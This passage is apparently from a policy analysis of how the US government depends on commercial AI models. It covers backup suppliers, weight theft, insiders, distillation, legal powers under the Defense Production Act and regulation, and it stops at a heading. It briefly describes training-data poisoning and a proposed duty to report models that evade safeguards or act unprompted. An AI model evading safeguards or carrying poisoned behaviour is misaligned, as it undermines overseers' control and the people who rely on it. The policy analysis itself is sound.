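The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agency depends on one model, and each year there is a 5 per cent chance that the supplier abruptly stops providing it. Without a backup, the agency needs 180 days to get a substitute working, and each of those days costs $1 million in extra labour and lost output. The expected loss is 0.05 × 180 × $1 million, or $9 million a year.

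A tested second supplier costs $6 million a year and cuts the gap to 10 days. An untested standby contract costs $2 million and cuts it to 120 days. The last row of the table assumes a 40 per cent chance that whatever stops the main model also stops the tested backup, perhaps because both run in the same cloud. If both stop, the gap is again 180 days.

| Arrangement (illustrative, $ million a year) | Expected loss | Cost of backup | Total |
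|---|---|---|---|
| No second supplier | 9.0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Untested standby contract | 6.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Tested second supplier | 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Tested second supplier with shared weak point | 3.9 | 6.0 | 9.9 |

In general, a second supplier is worth its yearly cost C when

p × L × (D − d) × (1 − q) > C

Here p is the yearly chance of an interruption, L is the loss per day, D and d are the days without a model before and after adding the backup, and q is the chance that the same event stops both the main model and the backup. With these figures, the backup pays for itself once a lost day costs more than about $700,000, but it is not worth buying if the two share a weak point.

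The answer changes if some interruptions come during a war. If one in five does, and each lost day then costs $20 million, the average daily loss rises to $4.8 million. The tested backup would then prevent about $41 million of expected loss a year, or about $24 million with the shared weak point. Nobody can really put a price on a day of worse targeting or slower intelligence, so a planner may find it more useful to work out how high the daily loss must be to justify the backup, then judge whether a loss that high is plausible.

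The formula treats p as fixed, but a backup can change it. A supplier has less reason to threaten withdrawal if it knows the customer can leave. The customer can also start more disputes because it has less to lose. The government itself chose the interruption in 2026.

### What the public evidence measures

Little direct public evidence exists on readiness. The published accounts of Claude's removal describe no mission that failed or ran late because of it, but they don't prove that none did. They also don't compare a unit's performance on the same task with the old and new models. Officials' percentages measure progress in carrying out an order, and user numbers measure adoption, so neither directly measures readiness.

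The rest is opinion and anecdote, some of it contradictory. In March an IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster. Grok could be both fast and inconsistent, and the models changed in the six months between these remarks. Michael had also led the negotiations that ended in the ban, so he had a reason to speak well of the replacements.

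One official told Vincent that a personal Claude subscription at home let them do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The complaint was mainly about GenAI.mil, which the official couldn't connect to other software or an email inbox, or use to build agents. These limits may vary, since the Pentagon was training sailors to build agents on it in July. If the estimate is roughly right for other staff, the software around the model may matter more to daily work than which company supplies the model.

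The events of 2026 provide evidence of how long an orderly replacement takes, since Anthropic's model kept working while the Pentagon looked for others. The accounts contain no figures on sudden loss, spare computing capacity, or work without a connection. The Pentagon could measure the effects of sudden loss by switching off a unit's main model without warning during an exercise, then recording how long the unit takes to recover and what mistakes it makes in the meantime.

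### Whether state ownership would help

If the government had owned Claude, it would have had no usage policy to dispute and so no six-month removal. It could also have kept an old version running for as long as it liked. Both would have helped readiness, and a buyer can get only part of these benefits by licensing a copy.

Yet much of the delay in 2026 came from inside the government. The Air Force took seven weeks to turn the April order into its own document of less than a page. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that some NSA staff lost access in June to a model their agency was already using, though the supplier had not withdrawn it. Two weeks earlier, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agencies wanted Mythos but that a lack of White House guidance was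 complicating its adoption. Officials would still have needed security approvals, tests and guidance if the model had been publicly owned.

Ownership would also make the pace of improvement depend on the budget. A writer in The Cipher Brief complains that funding didn't follow after Hegseth declared speed the priority in January. Commercial developers don't wait for an appropriation, and a Pentagon official told the Times that the department had recently put a version of Gemini into use within four days of its commercial release. That comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the commercial route, since four days leaves very little time for testing. Jack Shanahan, who founded Project Maven, told Breaking Defense that speed without proper testing is "a catastrophe waiting to happen".

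Skilled staff would be scarce under either arrangement. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relays a report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. If one of the government's most technically capable agencies wanted that much help to use a model, the government would need far more people to build the model's successors. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States "cannot replicate" this technology and can't easily give it up.

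The government could hire its own testers, approve spare machines in advance and keep a tested fallback without owning a developer, and it would need to do all three even if it owned one. A state-owned model could also fall behind its rivals, which is the same risk Michael raised in objecting to reliance on one supplier. The military would then have nothing better to switch to unless the government had kept buying from private companies.

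## Protecting the models from theft, sabotage and attack

Second suppliers and stored fallbacks protect a government against losing a model but don't stop others from stealing it, and every extra copy is another target for thieves. The table compares how five threats affect a commercial service on the supplier's servers, a licensed copy on classified servers, and a model that the state trains and runs in its own facility.

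| Threat | Commercial service | Licensed copy on classified servers | Government facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Depends on the developer and its cloud company | Same exposure at the developer, plus another copy to guard | Depends on the government |
| Disloyal insiders | Company staff, most without government vetting | Company staff before delivery, cleared staff afterwards | Cleared staff throughout |
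| Tampering with training data | Developer has to catch it | Developer has to catch it; government can test the result | Government has to catch it |
| Copying through outputs | Anyone who can buy access can try | Outsiders can't use this copy, but can use the public version | Outsiders can't try unless the state sells access |
| Attack on data centres | Many sites with commercial protection | A few guarded sites | A few guarded sites, perhaps only one |

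### Weights and insiders

A licensed copy adds only limited security because the developer keeps the original weights, which it needs to serve other customers and build the next model. Even if the Pentagon guarded its own copy perfectly, a foreign intelligence service could steal the same model, or a closely related one, from the developer. It could then use the model and study it for weaknesses that the Pentagon's copy probably shares. Because the original would keep working, the developer might not notice the theft for months. Keeping the model in a government facility removes the risk of theft from the developer only if the state holds the sole copy.

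An insider may be able to steal or sabotage a model without breaking in. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, is particularly worried about Chinese nationals working in American AI laboratories, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. A check based on nationality would miss an American who stole because they needed money, and it could drive away researchers whom the companies can't easily replace. Limiting each person's access and recording what they do helps against any insider. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Jackson of Texas offered in June, would have the Pentagon write non-binding guidance for contractors on vetting, access controls, auditing and monitoring.

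Government vetting is stricter, but it has failed too. Edward Snowden had a top secret clearance when he copied a huge number of National Security Agency files in 2013.

### Tampering before delivery

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the model later misbehaves. It happens before delivery, so running the model on a sealed network does not prevent it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* warns that because only a handful of companies build the underlying models, a flaw in one can spread to all the software built on it.

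Testing a model on delivery may not catch poisoning, as the government's lawyers argued against Anthropic. If the state trained its own model, it could check the data at the source. But it would probably still need much of the public text that companies use, which is too much for anyone to read in full.

Refining models with the military's own data creates a further risk. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, wants the Pentagon to keep refining frontier models with new data from war zones, subject to automated safety checks. This could make the models much more useful in the field. But the government would have to protect that data as carefully as the weights, because false data could affect the model as well as the analysts who read the data.

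### Copying a model through its outputs

Distillation means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's answers. Developers do this routinely with their own models. It becomes a security problem when a rival imitates a developer's model this way, because the rival needs only the model's answers, which the developer sells.

Elbaum calls distillation a major reason why Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones. On one public leaderboard, the gap fell from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent in 2026. This is consistent with Elbaum's argument, but the gap would also have narrowed if Chinese developers had caught up through their own research. To show how cheap distillation can be, Elbaum cites a Stanford imitation model that cost $600 in 2023. That sum covered only the last step, because the Stanford team started from a model that Meta had already trained.

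Elbaum proposes giving the military a head start. Pentagon liaisons inside the companies would look for important new capabilities, which the military would use exclusively for a time before public release. This would delay copying but not prevent it, and the developer would lose sales in the meantime. American hospitals and utilities would also have to wait, even though some need the new models to find flaws in their own systems. A model that the state never sold would avoid the copying that follows public release, but no other customers would share its cost.

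The developer is best placed to notice distillation because it can see who is sending questions and how many. But a pattern may become clear only when several developers compare their records, and they may hesitate to do so for fear of breaking antitrust law. A bill described in an announcement on Capitol Releases would give them a narrow exemption for sharing warnings about distillation. Another bill would have the US standards agency, NIST, develop guidance on distillation attacks, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

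### Attacks on data centres

In 2026 Iranian drones attacked Amazon data centres. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* mentions these attacks alongside Ukrainian drone strikes on the Russian online retailer Wildberries, and reports disruption to critical internet services. An enemy may therefore treat a commercial data centre as a target even if its owner does not consider itself part of a war.

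A drone can destroy the machines that run a model, but the developer can start again if it has the weights elsewhere. Storing copies elsewhere makes theft more likely, however. If each of n sites has a yearly chance d of destruction and t of theft, and these events are independent, then:

chance of losing every site = dⁿ

chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − t)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that a single site has a 5 per cent chance of losing the model (d) and a 2 per cent chance of having it stolen (t). With three sites, the chance of losing all three falls to about 1 in 8,000, but the chance of a theft rises to almost 6 per cent. In a real war the benefit would be smaller, because an enemy that could hit one site could probably hit the others.

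One possible compromise is to build private data centres on military bases, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 calls for a plan to do so. The bases already have guards, but they also contain other targets that an enemy might want to attack.

### Who sees the danger and who pays

A developer can monitor its own networks, staff and customers' queries. Intelligence agencies may know what a foreign service is planning, but they normally can't see the developer's internal activity. A ministry that buys access to a commercial service has very little of either kind of information. US law protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats, but a stopgap measure extends this protection only until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want it extended through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew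 cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

The developer of a commercial service pays for its security and spreads the cost over all its customers. If the government licenses a copy, it also pays for secure servers, guards and clearances, and if it uses its own facility, it pays for all the security. Congress has already moved some of the cost of securing military AI onto suppliers. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* explains that the 2026 defence law requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and make contractors comply with it. Contractors will presumably pass the expense on in their prices. Formally designating AI as critical infrastructure would shift some of the cost to taxpayers, since federal agencies provide designated sectors with services such as incident response, often for free.

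If a hostile army obtains a model, the developer loses sales and reputation, but soldiers and the public may suffer most of the harm. Suppose that a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and the rest of the country $20 billion, and that a new safeguard would reduce the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point. The safeguard is worth $20 million a year to the developer and $220 million to the country, including the developer. If it costs $50 million a year, the country would gain from it, but the developer has no financial reason to buy it. Private prison contractors have the same incentive when they cut costs at the public's expense. The state could correct this incentive by paying for the safeguard or requiring it, without owning the company.

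### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

In October 2026 Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed a bill that would let the Pentagon see more of what the developers see. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would cover companies with Pentagon deals worth $100 million or more for AI, subject to some further conditions, according to Vincent. The information they would have to disclose includes:

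- their security policies and measures for their models
- who has access to the weights and to training
- suspected incidents that materially affect the technology's security, integrity or availability
- any unauthorised access, theft or sabotage
- cases in which a model evaded safeguards, acted without prompting or behaved in other worrying ways

Each company would have to certify at least once every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. It would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. It would have to report a material vulnerability or worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the issue was material.

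Both deadlines depend on the company. The 72 hours never start if it doesn't detect the theft, and it can postpone the seven-day deadline by being slow to decide that a problem is material. The certification should help a little, because a company that kept quiet would have to certify a false or incomplete record within three months.

The $100 million threshold is a larger weakness, because the value of a company's contracts doesn't measure how dangerous the theft of its model would be. A developer without a large Pentagon contract wouldn't have to report anything, even if foreign spies wanted its model more than any other. Depending on its other conditions, the bill might also miss a developer whose model reaches the military through an integrator such as Palantir.

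The disclosures would themselves be worth stealing, because a spy could learn from them who has access to each company's weights. Hackers get into government systems too. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) describes regulators assuring Congress that they are vigilant after a Treasury system was breached.

Gillibrand had used the same two deadlines in a broader bill earlier in 2026. That bill's official text on GovInfo covered foreign attempts to obtain sensitive AI information as well as successful thefts. According to PRIA's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would also have barred most autonomous weapons and had no cosponsors. Gillibrand found a Republican partner for the narrower bill.

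The reporting duty probably has its best chance of becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. The Senate committee's June version, as published by Bill Sponsor, already had a section on "insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large artificial intelligence contractors". Jackson's House amendment included only the voluntary guidance. A separate draft from the House Armed Services Committee proposed a Pentagon programme to report and track AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

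On 8 December the House and Senate both released versions of the final bill, with some differences remaining, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee's announcement (2026) describes its text as negotiated and doesn't mention the contractor provision. Contractors don't have this duty yet. Under the October bill, the Pentagon would have 180 days after enactment to issue the rules, so even if the bill were signed in late December, the deadline would be about the end of June 2027.

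### The case for state-grade security

A hostile intelligence service can spend years on one target and recruit or threaten employees, and it doesn't need to make a profit. A company can't read classified warnings unless the government shares them, investigate its staff as a counterintelligence agency can, or defend its buildings against a military attack. Strict security also slows its researchers down, which can put it behind its competitors. If a model becomes as important as a weapon design, there is a good case for protecting it in the same way.

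Some senators accept part of this argument. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems* describes a bill from Todd Young and Mark Kelly that would have the National Security Agency build a framework for protecting AI systems from foreign theft, sabotage and espionage. The agency would identify vulnerabilities and issue guidance, and the companies would keep their models.

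The state can give a company much of the protection it lacks, including threat warnings, staff vetting, guards and expert testers. This is probably the most urgent step, because the developer holds the original weights under both of the arrangements that the Pentagon mainly uses. Giving a company the freedom to work slowly is harder. A public laboratory could accept rules that would make a commercial developer lose its lead, provided the government didn't put the laboratory under the same pressure to win.

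The government's own security may also not be good enough. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, the 2026 defence law ordered a review of how the Pentagon secures its AI systems, including any gaps, and set a deadline of 31 August for reporting the findings to Congress.

Keeping the state's best model at one government site would give spies and missile planners a single target. If several companies each hold a different model, the military would still have the others after a theft or strike at one company.

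Keeping a model secret can hide its faults. Millions of people use a commercial model, and outside researchers publish the problems they find. A secret model has far fewer testers, and some of them may be reluctant to embarrass their superiors. The House programme would partly address this through protected disclosures by service members, civilian employees and contractors, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a November proposal for a board that could bring in outside scrutiny. Secrecy also helps protect a model, because attackers can't practise on a model they can't reach. If the government licenses a copy of a commercial model, it benefits from the public's testing, but attackers can practise on the public version.

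An isolated copy also becomes less secure as it ages. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos has found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, whereas models a year earlier found fewer than 100. A sealed facility that relied on a year-old model to check its software could be badly outmatched by an attacker with a new one. The Senate committee wants a study of commercial software services on classified networks, which might speed up updates. But each update would come from a company whose staff and training data the government doesn't control.

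## Legal powers to direct a private developer

A government that owns no part of an AI company can give it orders, attach conditions to public funding, demand information or, if Congress passes a law allowing it, stop the company from releasing a model. The Defense Production Act gives the US government its broadest existing power of this kind. The Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026 but never did, so nobody knows for certain what it would have achieved.

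### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act (DPA) dates from the Korean War, and three of its original seven titles remain in force. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) sets out what each allows.

Title I lets the president compel companies through priority and allocation orders. A priority order makes a company accept a government contract and perform it ahead of its other work. The president may issue one whenever he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Wilful disobedience is a crime, with a maximum fine of only $10,000 but up to a year in prison. With an allocation order, the president decides who gets a material, service or facility. Before using one to control a material's distribution in the civilian market, he must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the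 government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply.

Presidents have seldom used allocation, but it could be the more powerful tool against an AI company. Anthropic depends on Amazon for much of its computing power, so an order moving Amazon's chips to a rival would hurt Anthropic without requiring Anthropic to do anything. Chips are also scarce, whereas a developer can copy a finished model at almost no cost.

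Title III lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and purchase commitments to expand production needed for national defence. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for the act in its 2027 budget, more than twice what Congress had provided since 2020. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticises presidents of both parties for turning a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. The government could use Title III to help pay for a data centre or a military version of a model, but a developer that dislikes the conditions can refuse the money.

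Title VII lets the president gather information, by subpoena if necessary. President Biden used this power in an October 2023 order that required developers to report on their largest training runs, their safety tests and how they protected model weights. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A president could therefore try to use Title VII, without waiting for Congress, to obtain some of what the Banks–Gillibrand bill would require, although a developer might argue that the act doesn't authorize this.

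Title VII also lets competing companies cooperate under government supervision with some protection from antitrust law. Trump seems to have started this process for munitions makers in June 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* quotes his memorandum as finding conditions that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense", the wording that triggers the procedure. AI developers that hesitate to share warnings about distillation might be able to use the same provision.

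### Whether Congress has renewed it

Most of the act, including the power to issue priority orders, expires unless Congress extends it. Congress has done so dozens of times, according to testimony by Levin (2025). Recent extensions have been short. The 2026 defence law moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The rules on cooperation between companies don't expire.

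A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to September 2031. It would also limit the president's use of priority orders to dealing with a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. This limit would be modest, because presidents declare national emergencies on their own authority. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August.

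The act's status after 30 September is less certain. In October the administration was still directing money under it, including to a pipeline that will carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York (Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026)). Officials evidently believed that the funding powers were still in force. That doesn't establish that Title I was still in force, and a developer that received a priority order in late 2026 would want its lawyers to check this first.

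### What an order could make a developer do

An order for a model that the developer already sells would be the easiest to defend. The government could demand a copy, or time on the developer's servers, ahead of commercial customers. But the Pentagon already had Claude in February 2026, so it would have gained little from such an order.

An order to supply the same model without usage limits is more doubtful. The government would argue that the president can require a company to perform a contract, and that removing the limits doesn't change the product. The developer would point to the Commerce Department's rules on priority orders, which let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". A usage policy that every customer has to accept looks like such a term. The government could reply that the phrase means price and delivery, and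 that Anthropic had already loosened its policy for military customers. It could also rewrite the rule. If the government won, the order would take effect at once, because the limits on Claude Gov are only promises.

Forcing a developer to retrain a model is harder still. Rules under the Defense Production Act let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and a model trained not to refuse military requests may be a product that doesn't exist yet. The closest precedent is from March 2020, when Trump invoked the act to make General Motors produce ventilators, which it had not made before. General Motors was already preparing to make them, so no court had to decide whether the act can force a company to create a new product. A developer could also argue that an order to change what its model will and won't say violates the First Amendment.

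The practical difference between these orders matters as much as the legal one. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier developer, describes a hypothetical in which the government obtains each order in turn. It first gets the existing model on its own terms. When that model falls behind, the government demands the newest one and finds that its refusals are built into the weights. Removing them requires new work from the people who objected.

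### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump's executive order on frontier AI avoids compulsion almost entirely. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers and the public therefore have no published threshold to consult. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would presumably not be covered.

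A developer may ask whether a model it is building is likely to qualify. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and may help choose those partners. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* notes that this part of the order expressly rules out a mandatory licence or approval before release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days of access, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. The Center also lists questions the order left open, including how officials will choose trusted partners. The order's binding instructions mostly concern the government's own cyber defences.

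The government still used orders alongside voluntary review. In the same month, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes. A developer that expects that kind of instruction has good reason to take part in voluntary review.

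By early August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). On 29 September Trump and six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

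### Proposals for binding powers

Some of the most detailed proposals for stronger powers come from the AI companies that would be subject to them. OpenAI published its blueprint the day after the June order. The blueprint would write recent state laws into federal law, stop states from adding their own, and strengthen CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). A week later, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)).

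Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further and outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and government control over the pace of the frontier, including a power to block risky training. Under the speed limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead.

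A confidential bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress was more cautious. The Next Web's October article *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reported that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators wouldn't need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had said in June that any such override should be "surgical". Anthropic admitted that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

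| Measure | Binding on developers? | Who examines the model | Can the government stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | No | Government, with a classified cyber test | No |
| September accord | No | The company and its auditors | No |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Yes | Outside evaluators, with no licence required | Only by proving imminent catastrophic risk in court |
| Amodei's November outline | Yes | Outside testers, and evaluators inside the company | Yes, including during training |

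A weakness of the court requirement in the leaked bill is that the government would need strong evidence of a catastrophe that hadn't happened yet, and the developer would hold most of that evidence. But a federal judge had just found that officials punished Anthropic for its speech, which gave the company an understandable reason to want a judge involved before officials could block its product. Its competitors might one day want the same protection.

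None of these proposals would be easy to enact. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the president to veto any heavy regulation.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had described Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Critics on the left make a similar charge but want more regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no rules are needed, but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down. Karpf argues that the industry shouldn't police itself even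 if Amodei is sincere.

Amodei's best reply is that Anthropic has begun to follow the rules before anyone else has to. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next, and that it has delayed part of the training of its next model by at least six weeks. But 14 days is far less than the 60 to 90 Amodei wants the law to require, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement. Investors may have thought that the wait would cost little, or that the proposed law would help an established company.

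Whether a rule favours the leader depends on the rule. As an illustration, suppose the leading developer produces a new generation of models every four months and a rival every six. In three years the leader produces nine generations and the rival six. If the law added a full three months to each cycle, the leader would produce about five and the rival four. The same wait costs the faster company more. (In practice it would add less than three months, because both could keep working with their older models.)

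Auditing, by contrast, burdens small developers more. Compliance costs of $50 million a year would be less than 0.2 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, which was roughly $30 billion in the spring, but half the revenue of a company that earns $100 million. Congress could exempt small developers, but it might then miss one with a dangerous model. So the speed limit seems to me a poor example of regulatory capture. The unlicensed evaluators in the leaked bill are a better example, because a developer could choose a lenient one.

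### Whether gradual control is nationalisation

One way to test Kalash's claim that nationalisation has already begun is to ask who holds the residual control rights. Anthropic still decides what to train, whom to hire, what to charge and what to do with its profits. If the government had owned Anthropic, it could have replaced the company's management when they refused the Pentagon's terms.

A power to block training would move one important decision to the state. The Food and Drug Administration has a similar power to keep a new medicine off the market, and few people would say that it has nationalised the drug companies. Officials could use the power to stop a project they dislike, but not to obtain a model that the company doesn't want to build. The claim that the state had nationalised an AI developer would be much more persuasive if the government also chose the company's directors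 or decided how the company used its computers.

Some forms of gradual control give the state part of what it wants from ownership. Kalash proposes that the state negotiate continuity obligations and escrow in return for public support. Continuity obligations would require a developer to keep important public services running, and escrow would have a third party hold essential material in case the developer fails. These terms would reduce dependence without giving officials any say over the company's other work.

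Calling all of this nationalisation also obscures the difference between a published law and what Tillipman calls regulation by contract. The objection to private contract terms also applies to secret safety measures and threats of exclusion.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) claims that governments have taken authority over every dual-use technology that changed the balance of state power, and that AI is following the same course, but the historical record is more varied. In 1946 Congress gave the US government a monopoly on owning fissile material, and it did not allow private companies to own reactors under licence until 1954. The government largely failed to control encryption. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted a chip that would have let officials decrypt private communications, but companies and users rejected it, and by 2000 the administration had relaxed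 most of its export limits on encryption.

Satellite photography fits the claim best. American companies may sell images from space, but their licences let the government restrict what they collect in a crisis. When the war in Afghanistan began in 2001, the Pentagon bought exclusive rights to one company's pictures of the country instead of using that power. The state controlled a strategic use of the satellite without owning it, and found it simpler to pay than to give an order. However, it could specify what it wanted as an area on a map, and the satellite was already in orbit.

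Grogan's solution is for governments to hold the weights of open models, which no supplier can withdraw. This works only if open models are good enough. The NSA apparently didn't think they were in 2026, since it kept using Mythos despite the ban on Anthropic.

### Where compulsion fails

An order binds the company, but its researchers can resign. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop them from joining a competitor, and many of the most valuable researchers are rich enough to leave on principle. In jhallard's scenario, the early effects are hard to see, as people stop working late and write more memos to protect themselves, and the modified model takes twice as long as usual. Then a few senior people leave, and the rest of the company slows down while others learn their jobs. Eventually, the government controls a company that is no longer at the frontier. The scenario is a thought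 experiment by someone who used to work in the industry, so it is better evidence of how such a failure could happen than of how likely it is.

The scenario also assumes that these people are hard to replace, and jhallard doubts that this will last. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June that AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies. If AI takes over more of the research, a developer might depend on 15 executives instead of 200 researchers, and governments have long experience of putting pressure on executives. A patient government might then get control without destroying what it wanted, which jhallard calls "nationalization by patience".

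Investors are another source of resistance. A developer has to raise money for its next model, and jhallard expects investors to pay less for technology that the state might requisition. Events in 2026 only weakly support this. After the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company still sold shares to the public at $83, and they were trading at about $98 at the end of November. But the government had only stopped buying from Anthropic and tried to stop others from doing so. Investors might have reacted differently if it had forced Anthropic to retrain Claude.

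Litigation is slow compared with AI development. Courts took about six months to decide each of Anthropic's two lawsuits. By the time a court settled whether the government could demand a particular model, that model might be out of date. Delay doesn't always help the company, because a court can leave an order in force while it considers the case, as the D.C. Circuit did with the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic.

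The hardest problem may be writing the order. Officials can't just demand the same model without the refusals, because developers don't fully understand how training a model to refuse affects its other abilities. Officials could instead specify a test, for example that the new model answer at least 990 of 1,000 sample military requests and score within two points of the old one on a set of other tasks. A reluctant developer could pass with a model that failed on requests outside the sample, and officials might not find out until someone needed it to answer one. To write a better test, the government would need people who understand the model almost as well as its developers do, and it would have to hire many of them from the same companies.

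## Critical-infrastructure status and utility regulation

An order directs one company, and officials must issue another whenever they want something else, a problem that standing rules for a whole industry avoid. American law has two very different kinds of such rules, and many power companies come under both. Energy is a critical-infrastructure sector, so the Department of Energy shares threat warnings with power companies and helps them plan for attacks. State law also treats many of these companies as utilities, which lets state commissions set their prices and make them connect new customers. An AI developer would mostly get help from critical-infrastructure status and duties from utility regulation.

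### What critical-infrastructure status does

Each of the 16 critical-infrastructure sectors has at least one lead agency, formally called a sector risk management agency. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018 within the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates the system, as the Congressional Research Service explains. CISA also leads half of the sectors.

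| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| CISA, for Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
| The Pentagon | Defence industrial base |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture, with Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Healthcare and public health |
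| Homeland Security, with the General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |
| Homeland Security, with Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |

Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told CyberScoop that critical-infrastructure designation marks an industry as part of a function that the population and economy depend on. Companies in a designated sector can get security software, tailored threat intelligence, and help keeping their operations running during an attack. They also get more attention when agencies allocate limited staff and money.

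Critical-infrastructure status doesn't change ownership, and it gives the government no right to use a company's product or change its terms of sale. If AI had been a sector in February 2026, CISA could have helped Anthropic defend against hackers, but Hegseth would have had no better claim to Claude without restrictions. Some designated companies face strict rules, but these come from other laws. For example, CISA leads the sectors that contain nuclear plants and shopping malls, and only the nuclear plants need a federal licence to operate.

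Designation could still give the government some indirect leverage. The Defense Production Act counts protecting and restoring critical infrastructure as part of national defence. The act has its own definition of critical infrastructure, so a president wouldn't need a formally designated AI sector to invoke the act, but designation would be useful evidence in court.

Critical-infrastructure status might also bring a duty to report cyberattacks. A 2022 law requires the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to make critical-infrastructure companies report them, and CISA proposed a rule in April 2024. The rule still wasn't final in May 2026, when CISA rescheduled public meetings about how many companies the rule should cover and how much work it should require of them (CISA 2026).

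### The case for an AI sector

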